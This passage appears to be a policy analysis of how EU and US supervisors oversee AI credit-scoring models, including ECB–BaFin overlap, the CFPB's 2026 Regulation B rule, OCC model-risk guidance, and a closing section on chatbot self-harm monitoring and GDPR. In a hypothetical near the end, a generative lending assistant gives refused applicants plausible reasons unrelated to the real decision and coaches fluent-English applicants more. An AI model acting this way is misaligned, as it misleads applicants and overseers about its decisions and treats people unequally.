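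Random inspection is better at finding faults that many banks share than faults at a single bank. If a supervisor picks three of the 30 banks at random and tests their assistants, it will find a fault that all 30 share, provided the test includes a question about overdraft fees. If only one bank has the fault, the chance of picking that bank is 10%. Random checks therefore work well for small harms that add up across many firms, but they would probably miss a single failing bank like Northern Rock.

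## Two EU supervisors for one credit-scoring model

Supervisors need legal authority over a model before they can decide how closely to watch it. Two EU laws give them that authority over a large euro-area bank's credit model. The AI Act applies because the model scores individual people, and banking law applies because the model helps set the bank's capital. Each law has its own supervisor, so two supervisors may be examining the same software.

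### How the two laws meet

The AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, except in fraud detection. It also exempts models that calculate capital requirements, though only in recital 58, part of the Act's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override the articles, so the capital-model exemption has a weaker legal basis than the list of high-risk uses.

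Under Article 144(1)(b) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU's main law on bank capital, a bank may calculate capital from its own estimates only if those estimates also play an essential role in approving credit and managing risk. Bankers call this the use test. Without it, a bank could lend on realistic estimates and calculate its capital from ones that understate risk. The test discourages this because estimates that understate risk will cost the bank money if it also has to lend on them.

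In typical consumer lending, the bank uses the same model score to decide which applicants to approve and to calculate capital. To calculate capital, it sorts borrowers into grades by score, works out from past loans how often each grade defaults, and puts that figure into the capital formula. If developers change how the model calculates the score, some applicants cross the approval cut-off and some borrowers move to a different grade.

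A bank could try to avoid the overlap by building separate models for lending and for capital. It is allowed to use different estimates for the two purposes if it can justify the difference, such as a safety margin added only to the capital figures. But two unrelated models would fail the use test, so separate models would probably still share data, variables or the score itself.

### The ECB's warning

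The European Central Bank (2026) described the resulting problem in its March 2026 opinion on the draft Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act that summer. Because its mandate is only prudential, the ECB understands that market surveillance authorities are responsible for finding breaches of the AI Act and enforcing it, and it doesn't have to apply the Act in its own supervision.

The ECB therefore assesses the capital model while a market surveillance authority assesses the scoring model, and the two could give a bank "different and potentially conflicting guidance". They will also most likely do their assessments at different times, partly because a bank needs the ECB's permission before it uses a capital model or materially changes it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the bank itself checks that its credit-scoring system complies before using it, and the authority can inspect the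 system at any time afterward.

Suppose the imaginary bank is German and large enough for the ECB to supervise it. In 2028 the ECB sees that losses exceed the forecast and tells the bank to correct its estimates. The bank rebuilds the model to give lower scores to applicants with thin credit files, and the ECB approves the new version. A year later, the market surveillance authority finds that the new version leads the bank to reject many reliable applicants in group B, and orders the bank to retrain the model on better data.

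If the retraining is a material change, the bank has to ask the ECB for permission again, which can take months. In the meantime, it could use the new score for lending and the old one for calculating capital, but then it might fail the use test. Or it could keep using the old score for lending, even though one of its supervisors has told it to replace that score.

Better communication would help. If the ECB had known about the concern over group B in 2028, it could have asked for better data at the start and saved the bank a year. But the ECB acknowledged that even proper information exchange would not completely resolve the root cause, which is that closely linked models are subject to potentially conflicting requirements. If no better data existed, the bank would have to choose between lower losses and more approvals in group B, and its supervisors might disagree about which to choose.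 The AI Act has no equivalent of the PRA's power to overrule the FCA, so neither authority could settle the disagreement.

The AI Act also relies on banking law, which makes information exchange more important. To avoid double reporting, it treats a bank as meeting some of the Act's duties, including the duty to monitor a high-risk system in use, if the bank complies with similar duties under financial law. The ECB welcomed this arrangement but noted that banking supervisors generally "will not or cannot" review AI Act requirements and pursue breaches.

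The imaginary bank might monitor its model by comparing total defaults with the forecast. This could satisfy a prudential supervisor, and so count as monitoring under the AI Act, without showing that the model refuses reliable people in group B. The market surveillance authority could still use other parts of the Act, such as the data quality requirements. But the ECB might have the monitoring reports, and the AI Act would not require it to look for unfair refusals in them.

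### Why the EBA found no contradiction

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed banking rules, had been more reassuring four months earlier. It compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions, according to Regulation Tomorrow. It also saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or review existing ones.

Both conclusions can be right. The EBA compared the texts of the laws, and two laws are compatible if a bank can obey both. The ECB was worried about the effects of having two authorities with different priorities apply those laws to related models.

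The Capital Requirements Regulation requires the data used to build a capital model to represent the bank's actual borrowers, while the AI Act requires training data that suits the people on whom the bank will use the system (here, all applicants). In the worked example, group B makes up 30% of applicants (3,000 of 10,000) but 20% of borrowers (1,260 of 6,160). One dataset can't match both proportions, but the bank can meet both requirements by keeping two datasets or giving some records more weight.

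The supervisors could still disagree about how the bank should meet these requirements, and give it conflicting instructions even though the laws are compatible. The bank has no repayment records for the people it refused, so to represent all applicants it would have to estimate whether they would have repaid. A market surveillance authority might welcome these estimates because they bring more of group B into the data, while the ECB might distrust them because they aren't based on observed defaults.

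The EBA expected the authorities to need help with this, so it planned to promote a common approach and cooperation between financial supervisors and market surveillance authorities in 2026 and 2027. That should reduce accidental conflicts, but the EBA can't give the ECB a mandate to protect applicants.

### A proposal to exempt simple models

The European Central Bank (ECB) also proposed reducing the overlap by removing simpler credit models from the high-risk category. Many banks score applicants with logistic regression, which adds up a fixed set of weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. Anyone who has the weights can see how much each factor mattered. The ECB argued that the AI Act's strictest duties suit complex or self-learning systems, and that regression models already face extensive prudential scrutiny. Its proposal kept the duties for regressions used within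 a more complex system.

Transparent weights make a model's faults easier to find but don't prevent them. Blattner and Nelson's study suggests that a logistic regression trained on thin credit files could refuse many of the same reliable people as a more advanced model. The ECB's reliance on prudential scrutiny is also hard to reconcile with its own statement that prudential supervisors generally won't or can't pursue breaches of the AI Act. The exemption would have left market surveillance authorities unable to apply the high-risk rules to many of the models that decide who gets a loan.

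The legislators did not change the list of high-risk uses, so credit scoring stays on it whatever the technique. However, a plain logistic regression may not count as an "AI system". European Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some uses of regression from the definition, but it isn't clear that they exclude credit scoring.

### Who the second supervisor is

Article 74(6) of the AI Act makes a country's financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for high-risk systems that a financial institution supplies or uses in direct connection with its financial services. Under Article 74(7), a country may choose a different authority, as long as it ensures coordination. The AI Office's exclusive competence doesn't extend to these systems when the bank is the provider.

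The market surveillance authority has strong powers to get information. Under the amended law, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, it has a right to full access to the documentation and the data that the provider used to train, validate and test the system. It can also see the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

Article 74(7) also creates the duty to report relevant findings to the ECB. The ECB wanted to extend this duty to market surveillance authorities that aren't banking supervisors. Without that extension, a country that assigned market surveillance to its telecoms regulator, for example, might have nobody clearly required to tell the ECB about a faulty credit model.

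### Germany's choice

Germany put BaFin, its financial regulator, in charge of overseeing AI in most of the financial sector. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the lower house of parliament adopted the law in June 2026 and the upper house consented in July. The law took effect on July 29, when the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks such as energy and telecoms, became the main market surveillance authority, covering everything the law doesn't assign to another body (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

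The official text, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), expressly makes BaFin responsible even where the ECB is the bank's prudential supervisor. It also covers any AI system directly connected with a regulated financial activity, whereas Article 74(6) covers only high-risk ones. BaFin might therefore oversee the customer assistant that misquoted overdraft fees, if advice on account fees counts as a direct connection.

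Supervision of AI is still divided within a single bank. In PYMNTS's *German Financial Regulator BaFin to Monitor Banks’ AI Use*, a BaFin director says the regulator will step in when firms use AI for activities that need its authorization. Sorting job applications is not such an activity. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2026), a letter from the German banking associations, noted that under the draft law the Bundesnetzagentur would be responsible for AI in banks' personnel departments.

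The table shows who would answer the main questions about a German bank's credit model.

| Question | Bank under direct ECB supervision | Smaller bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the bank have enough capital? | ECB | BaFin, with the German central bank |
| Does the credit-scoring system comply with the AI Act? | BaFin | BaFin |
| Does the bank respect consumers' collective interests? | BaFin | BaFin |
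| Does the bank use applicants' personal data lawfully? | Data protection authority | Data protection authority |

At a smaller bank, BaFin can consider capital and fairness together. usd's *Bafin to Supervise AI in the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that BaFin intends to align market surveillance closely with its prudential supervision. If the imaginary bank were small, the same authority could reject the stricter cut-off and ask for better data before the bank rebuilt anything. The drawback, which Taylor saw in single regulators, is that BaFin could trade fairness against soundness without anyone outside noticing.

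However, most smaller banks calculate capital from percentages fixed in law, not from their own models, so the use test doesn't apply to them. The banks that do use their own models are mostly large, and the ECB supervises those directly. Germany has therefore combined the two roles in one authority mainly for smaller banks, where the roles are least likely to conflict. EU law still separates them for the large banks under ECB supervision, where conflict is most likely.

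The ECB supervises each large bank through a joint team that includes national supervisors, so a BaFin employee may already have read the validation report for the capital model. But confidentiality rules restrict what supervisors may do with such reports, even when the market surveillance staff also work for BaFin. BaFin's own prudential rules have also become less relevant to these banks because, according to Deloitte, a June 2026 revision of its risk management rules excluded banks under direct ECB supervision.

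German law makes some communication easier. Other market surveillance authorities normally send their AI Act reports through the Bundesnetzagentur, but BaFin may report directly to EU institutions if there are legal reasons not to use that route. The Bundesnetzagentur also runs a central complaints office. An applicant refused by the imaginary bank could complain there without knowing which authority is responsible, and the office would forward the complaint to BaFin. BaFin might first learn about group B from such a complaint, because the AI Act doesn't provide for the ECB to tell it.

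### The missing gateway

The European Central Bank had asked the legislators to fix this. It observed that the AI Act mainly treats the ECB as a recipient of information, and it proposed an explicit legal basis for the ECB to share prudential information, under professional secrecy, only with authorities that needed it. It wanted a similar arrangement between national banking supervisors and market surveillance authorities, so that they could share, for example, details of how a bank governs its AI systems and information that affects the bank's risk profile. The ECB said it was unclear how the authorities could coordinate in practice without an explicit legal basis.

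The legislators didn't adopt the proposal. The final text of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Article 74 as it was, and none of its recitals mentions the ECB's request. The legislators knew about the opinion, because they listed it among the documents they had taken into account. It may have come too late to change the text. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted its first amendments on March 26, only 13 days after the date of the opinion.

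The same regulation did strengthen cooperation between market surveillance authorities and the authorities that protect fundamental rights. The amended Article 77 requires them to help each other, including by exchanging information where necessary. An equality body can therefore get documents about the credit model from BaFin, and BaFin can get information from the equality body.

Even without the gateway, BaFin can demand the training data and test results from the bank directly, so it has the mandate, the powers and a way to get most of the evidence. But it may not know when to ask. If an ECB inspector noticed that the capital model performed badly for applicants with thin files, BaFin would have good reason to examine refusals, but it might not hear about the problem for years. General banking law may allow some exchanges of information, though the ECB evidently didn't think it could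 rely on that.

### When the duties start

BaFin has its new role well before the main rules on credit scoring apply. The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published the amendment postponing them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

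Many existing models will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer, because a credit-scoring system that a bank puts into use before December 2, 2027 becomes subject to them only once the bank significantly changes its design. This could discourage repairs. Suppose the imaginary bank knows in early 2028 that its model treats group B badly. It may have no duties under the high-risk rules if it leaves the model alone, but if it redesigns the model to fix the problem, it may have to meet all of them, including those on documentation, data quality and human oversight.

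The ECB could also accidentally bring the scoring system under the high-risk rules by ordering a correction to the capital model that forces the bank to redesign the score. How often this happens will depend on what counts as a significant change. Banks recalibrate their models regularly, and small adjustments probably won't all qualify.

IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that Isaca, an association of IT auditors, is urging banks to test for bias now. Retraining a model, revising its data and adapting internal procedures takes months. Banks may use sensitive personal data in the tests under strict conditions. A bank that breaks the rules after they start to apply could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

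In the meantime, applicants have some protection under a new consumer credit directive, which EU countries had to apply from November 20, 2026. It gives them the right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. Data protection law already gave them similar rights.

### Data protection authorities as a third supervisor

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A company may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. There must also be safeguards, such as the chance to have a human reconsider the decision.

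The leading case on credit scores involved SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the result to banks and other companies, but doesn't lend money itself. A woman who couldn't get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described the method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to take further action, so she went to court.

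The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. The court was concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would owe one but couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

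The ruling closed the gap by extending the law to the company that had the information. It dealt with scores from an outside agency, but a bank that uses its own model faces a similar question. If loan officers at the imaginary bank almost always follow the score, a data protection authority may doubt that a human is making the decision. It could order the bank to explain its refusals or stop using the model in that way, and could also fine the bank.

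In a February 2025 ruling on an Austrian case, the court added that an applicant is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the score. If the agency claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The authority can therefore receive technical details that a financial supervisor would also find useful.

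Data protection decisions can also affect a bank's capital. On the day of the first SCHUFA ruling, the court decided in two related cases that credit agencies may not keep records of a person's release from remaining debts after insolvency for longer than the public register does. The German register kept them for six months, while SCHUFA had kept them for three years. People who have been insolvent may be more likely to default again, so removing the record could make a model slightly less accurate. The ECB might then find that the model's predictions had worsened, and the bank couldn't lawfully restore the old data to correct them.

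Under the AI Act, the Bundesnetzagentur would probably oversee SCHUFA as the provider of a scoring system, because SCHUFA doesn't appear to be one of the types of firm that German law assigns to BaFin. BaFin would oversee a bank that used the scores. If a bank blamed SCHUFA for unfair refusals, the two authorities would have to work out together whether the fault lay in the score or in the bank's cut-off.

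Article 77 should help the data protection authority cooperate with BaFin and the ECB, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If the authority learned why the imaginary bank's model gives lower scores to people with little credit history, it could tell BaFin, and BaFin should tell the ECB if the fault might affect the bank's soundness. If the ECB discovered the fault first, the AI Act would not expressly allow it to tell BaFin or the data protection authority.

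## How US rules on credit models changed in 2026

The ECB would need an information gateway less if one supervisor examined each credit model for both kinds of harm. US national banks had a similar arrangement for almost three decades. Their supervisor, the OCC, used a single bulletin to tell examiners to check credit-scoring models for soundness and for discrimination. The OCC withdrew the bulletin in April 2026. Five days later, another agency published a rule that ended coverage of unintentional discrimination under the main federal regulation on fair lending.

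### One bulletin, two sets of questions

The OCC issued Bulletin 1997-24 after its examiners found national banks misusing credit scores. Some banks had applied a model to products or regions it wasn't built for. Others let loan officers override the score too often, or used inputs that might be discriminatory. Half of the bulletin's appendix covered soundness, and the other half covered fair lending law.

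On soundness, the OCC wanted to know whether the people in a model's original data resembled the bank's current customers, and whether the bank compared predictions with results. It expected both front-end and back-end reports. Front-end reports compare current applicants with those in the original data, so they can warn of trouble before anyone defaults. Back-end reports track missed payments and the results of overrides. Banks that bought their models had to do this too, and the OCC treated the vendor's recommended checks as a minimum.

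On fair lending, the appendix separated three kinds of discrimination. Overt discrimination means scoring a protected characteristic such as race or sex. (Age was a partial exception, because a statistically sound model could use it as long as applicants aged 62 or over didn't lose points for it.) Disparate treatment means handling similar applicants differently, for instance by helping one person improve an application but not another. The OCC would find an unlawful disparate impact only if an input met four conditions:

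- it looks neutral;
- the bank applies it evenly to everyone;
- it disproportionately harms a protected group;
- business necessity doesn't justify it, or a comparably predictive input would do the job with a less discriminatory result.

Some of the same evidence served both halves of the appendix.

| What the examiner looked at | Soundness question | Fair lending question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation | Does the score still predict repayment? | Is the model sound enough to use age lawfully? |
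| Separate models for different customers | Did developers build each model for the people it scores? | Does the split follow a protected characteristic, or a stand-in such as speaking Spanish? |
| Overrides | Are there so many that the score no longer controls risk? | Do they favor one group over equally qualified people in another? |

An examiner who asked for the override records to check soundness therefore already had much of the evidence on discrimination.

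However, the bulletin protected borrowers less than the four conditions suggest. If an input was statistically related to repayment and had an understandable connection with creditworthiness, the OCC would treat it as justified without further inquiry. The imaginary bank's model gives low scores to people with short credit histories. Length of history predicts repayment, and the reason is easy to understand, so an examiner would probably have accepted it even if rent records would have identified more of the reliable people in group B.

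Congress later divided the work, and since 2011 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has written the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The CFPB also examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with that law. The OCC still examines smaller national banks for both soundness and compliance.

### New guidance on model risk

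In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on all kinds of models banks use, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. It asked banks to validate their models and have independent experts challenge them, much as the PRA later did in Britain.

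The three agencies replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps much of the technical advice, including that banks should test a model before using it, compare its output with real results, and have qualified people question it. The law firm Davis Polk calls the new approach more principles-based.

The new guidance defines a model more narrowly. The 2011 guidance covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. The new guidance covers only "complex" methods and excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A typical credit score still counts as a model because it uses statistics to estimate the chance of default. But a fixed rule to refuse anyone with less than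 two years of credit history probably wouldn't count, even if it turned away more people than the score did.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk from adverse consequences to "adverse financial consequences". Under this wording, wrongly refusing an applicant matters only if it costs money, and the guidance focuses on costs to the bank. It doesn't mention discrimination. Banks are supposed to focus on material models, judged by each model's purpose and how much business relies on it. A bank may decide that a model for a small loan program is immaterial and do little more than list and monitor it, although hundreds of applicants may depend on the result.

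The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but also relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do things that community banks traditionally don't. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls themselves.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticize a bank for not following it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says, slightly more carefully, that non-compliance "alone" won't lead to criticism. The legal change is smaller than it sounds, because US supervisory guidance never had the force of law and the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 against criticizing banks merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor management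 of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. But an examiner who finds that nobody validated a credit model now has to explain what law the bank broke or how the lack of validation endangers the bank.

In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, the OCC also rescinded the 1997 bulletin and its appendix. The new guidance replaces only the soundness half. Fair lending law didn't change as a result, and examiners have other procedures for enforcing it, but the OCC no longer puts both sets of questions about a conventional credit score in one document. (Its November 2026 framework does so mainly for generative and agentic systems.)

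### The CFPB drops disparate impact

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the detailed rules, Regulation B, at the time, stated in 1977 that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. That statement stayed in the regulation for almost 50 years. In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other federal bodies agreed that ECOA covered disparate impact.

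A 2025 executive order directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include disparate-impact liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). The CFPB proposed its rule revising Regulation B that November. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule came out on April 22, 2026, and took effect on July 21.

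Under the new text, a neutral-looking input is illegal only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it to help or hurt people because of that characteristic. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders use to reach groups with poor access to loans. Through such a program, the imaginary bank could have lent to people in group B with little credit history so that they could build a repayment record. Critics say for-profit lenders have effectively lost that option.

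The CFPB based its argument on the wording of ECOA. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports the agency's point that the Supreme Court has never held that every anti-discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims. Where the Court has allowed them, it has relied on words about effects, such as the federal employment statute's ban on some practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. ECOA has no such phrase and only bans discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic. The CFPB concluded that the best reading of these words excludes disparate impact, and that it therefore didn't need to consider the law's purpose.

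Critics set out their case in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the first lawsuit against the rule. They note that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment. This argument is weaker than it looks because the phrase comes from the Court's opinion, not the employment statute. Their historical evidence is better. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments cited *Griggs*, and Congress declined in 1995 and 1997 to pass bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. Still, a bill can fail for many reasons, and judges who focus on a law's text may give a committee report little weight.

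The plaintiffs also object to how the CFPB made the rule. The public had 32 days to comment, including Thanksgiving. The plaintiffs say that the CFPB didn't properly weigh costs and benefits, skipped a required consultation with small businesses, and had an acting director with no lawful authority to issue rules. If a court accepts only the procedural objections, the CFPB could repeat the process and adopt the same rule.

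Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, notes that the plaintiffs didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, which could have kept the old rule in place during the case. As a result, no court had to decide the dispute before the new rule took effect. The two sides are exchanging written arguments until January 12, 2027. According to the blog, the loser will likely appeal and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority "may well" side with the CFPB.

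On October 29 the National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes their objections to all three parts of the rule. A second court could disagree with the first, which would make an eventual Supreme Court case more likely.

### Fewer routine checks at small banks

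The OCC had already reduced its fair lending work. Its policy used to require examiners to assess every lender's fair lending risk in each 12-to-18-month supervisory cycle. From January 1, 2026, the OCC's *Examinations* (2025) ended that requirement for community banks, which it defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets. Examiners can still do an assessment if they think a bank needs one.

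The OCC reasoned that most community banks are well run, have enough capital and take few risks, so examiners should spend their time on material financial risks. The law still requires examiners to conduct a full on-site examination in every cycle, but they will collect less information and rely more on quarterly monitoring and the bank's own reports.

That may be a sensible way to look for financial trouble, since losses eventually show up in a bank's accounts, but wrongful refusals of credit don't show up there. Periodic fair lending assessments gave examiners a reason to ask about refusals even when a bank looked healthy. Examiners now need another reason, such as a complaint, and applicants rarely know enough about a model to complain about it.

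### Who can still act

These changes affect ownership differently. Some remove a mandate, while others leave it in place but make it less likely that anyone will find the problem. When an agency has overlooked a harm, officials can often close the gap by sharing information or assigning the job to someone, but if the agency has decided not to regulate the harm, somebody has to persuade or overrule it.

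The table applies this to a biased score that makes money, a faulty score at a small bank, and a generative AI assistant that helps with lending.

| What remains | Biased but profitable score | Faulty score at a small bank | Generative lending assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on intentional discrimination | Applies, but nobody intended the bias | Applies, but nobody intended the bias | Applies, but intent may be hard to establish |
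| Private lawsuits | Possible, but borrowers rarely have evidence | Possible, but borrowers rarely have evidence | Possible, especially if the bank gives false reasons for a refusal |
| State law | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |
| Safety-and-soundness powers | Little use, because the bank gains | Strong once someone notices the losses | Available if the assistant endangers the bank |
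| Why federal oversight is thin | Decision not to regulate | Decision to check less often | Decision postponed |

#### The biased but profitable score

Suppose a large national bank's model predicts that 8% of one group of 2,000 borrowers will default, when the true figure is 5%. Each borrower has a $10,000 loan, and the bank loses 45% of a loan on default. The bank builds $360 of expected losses into the price of each loan, when $225 would be enough, so together these borrowers pay $270,000 too much. Nobody intended the overcharge, and a different model input would correct it.

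Under the old Regulation B, the CFPB could have pursued the bank for disparate impact. Now it would need evidence that the bank intended to discriminate, and showing that the bank knew about the overcharge might not be enough. US courts generally ask whether a company chose a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. The bank could therefore discover the error, keep the model because it makes money, and still have a defense.

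Other federal agencies are unlikely to step in. The OCC's soundness powers are of little use when losses are lower than forecast. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many non-bank lenders, has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Moving the model to a non-bank lender therefore wouldn't restore the missing federal mandate.

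Borrowers can sue under ECOA themselves, and a judge doesn't have to accept the CFPB's reading of it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. For mortgages, borrowers can also use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. But ECOA protects lenders that relied in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. If the critics win in court in 2027 or later, lenders may still escape liability for what they did before then.

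Borrowers also have little evidence, because each sees only one interest rate and can't tell whether the model overcharges a whole group. Lenders are the most likely to find out, and they tested their models and looked for fairer ones partly because of the threat of disparate-impact claims. BLDS and SolasAI, two of the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit, sell this kind of analysis and say they have lost work as lenders respond to the new rule. They have a commercial interest in the case, but if they are right, everyone else will have less evidence to use.

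State law may fill part of the gap. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The argument has some merit, since US lenders can't lawfully correct a model by adding race or gender, as Coots and colleagues did. But they can correct it in other ways, such as removing an input and retraining the model.

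A state would also have trouble getting evidence from a national bank. Under a 2009 Supreme Court decision, a state attorney general can sue such a bank for breaking a valid state lending law but can't inspect it as the OCC does. In a state with a disparate-impact law, the attorney general may therefore have a mandate and some powers, while the OCC can get the information. If the OCC found the bias, the state couldn't act until the OCC or somebody else told it. States have more direct access to insurers, which they examine themselves.

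The CFPB deliberately left this gap at the federal level. It considered unintentional discrimination, read thousands of objections and went ahead. It would say that Congress made the choice by leaving discriminatory effects out of ECOA, although the executive order suggests that the administration also preferred this outcome. Better cooperation between agencies wouldn't help, because none of them would have a mandate to address unintentional discrimination. A court, Congress or a future CFPB would have to restore that mandate.

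#### The faulty score at a small bank

If the small bank from the earlier example, whose model underestimates defaults in group B, is a national bank, the OCC is responsible for its soundness and also examines its compliance with ECOA. One authority could therefore still connect the unexpected losses with the refusals.

The bank, though, no longer has the 1997 checklist, and the new guidance usually won't cover it. If it stops producing front-end reports, it may not notice that its applicants differ from those in the model's original data. Poor loans can take up to two years to show, so an examiner could visit once or twice and see nothing wrong. Eventually the unexpected losses would reach 11% of the bank's capital, which should get the OCC's attention. The OCC could order a correction if the bank's handling of the model was unsafe or unsound.

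The OCC is therefore still responsible for addressing the danger to the bank, although it may act late. It has chosen to check small banks less often, but it hasn't given up any authority over their soundness. However, it no longer has a federal disparate-impact rule to enforce against the harm to reliable people in group B. It might ask for better data to reduce the bank's losses, which would help them too. But it would have no similar reason to object if the bank instead raised its cut-off and refused more of them.

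#### The generative lending assistant

Suppose a bank uses a generative AI assistant to talk to applicants, read their bank statements and recommend whether to lend. The assistant passes each applicant's income to a conventional credit-scoring model. If the assistant regularly understates the earnings of people with several part-time jobs, the model will overstate their credit risk.

The April guidance covers the score but not the assistant. A careful validator might still trace the problem to the income figures, because the guidance calls for banks to check the quality of a model's inputs. If the assistant made the recommendation by itself, without a conventional score, the guidance wouldn't apply at all. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still address these risks. The guidance itself states that a bank's own risk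 management should cover tools that fall outside the guidance.

Existing law also covers some of what an assistant does. ECOA requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons if the applicant asks for them. If the assistant produces a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision, the bank may have broken the law whether or not it meant to discriminate. The OCC, the CFPB and the applicant can all enforce this duty.

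Unequal help is harder to deal with. The 1997 bulletin warned that staff might coach one applicant and not another. An AI assistant might also do this, for example by giving fuller advice to people who write fluent English. If a loan officer favored some applicants because of their national origin, that would be disparate treatment. If software did so and nobody at the bank planned or noticed it, a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

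Of the three cases, this comes closest to an ordinary gap, but the agencies left it knowingly. They excluded generative and agentic AI while they considered what to do, and in April they promised a request for information on model risk "in the near future", focusing particularly on banks' use of AI. They don't appear to have published it by early December 2026. OCC examiners can use the agency's November framework in the meantime, but it doesn't bind the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

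State attorneys general have taken their concerns about AI to Congress. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the attorneys general want lawmakers to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance during the year.

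## When safety and privacy rules meet in one system

Two authorities also oversee many AI systems outside finance. A chatbot can harm users by responding badly when they are in danger, and the company that runs it can harm them by mishandling what they reveal. A safety authority usually deals with the first harm and a privacy authority with the second. The two authorities may disagree about the same data, as in the earlier example of stored chat records.

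### How a chatbot company detects a suicidal user

Some people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. At the time, ChatGPT had no feature for alerting a relative.

It has had one for adults since May 2026. A user names a trusted person, who has to accept the role. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes what happens next:

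1. An automated system monitors the user's messages for talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger.
2. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the trusted contact.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, if possible within an hour.
4. If the reviewers are also worried, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up. It contains no details or transcripts.

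OpenAI then has to decide how long to keep the messages, the automated result and the reviewers' notes.

Each step uses health data, which the EU's GDPR bans companies from processing unless an exception applies. The software's prediction that somebody is suicidal probably counts as health data too, even if it's wrong. Explicit consent is one exception, and it suits a feature that users switch on themselves much better than it suits monitoring everyone. Another exception covers protecting a person's life, but only when the person is incapable of consenting, and most people typing to a chatbot are capable.

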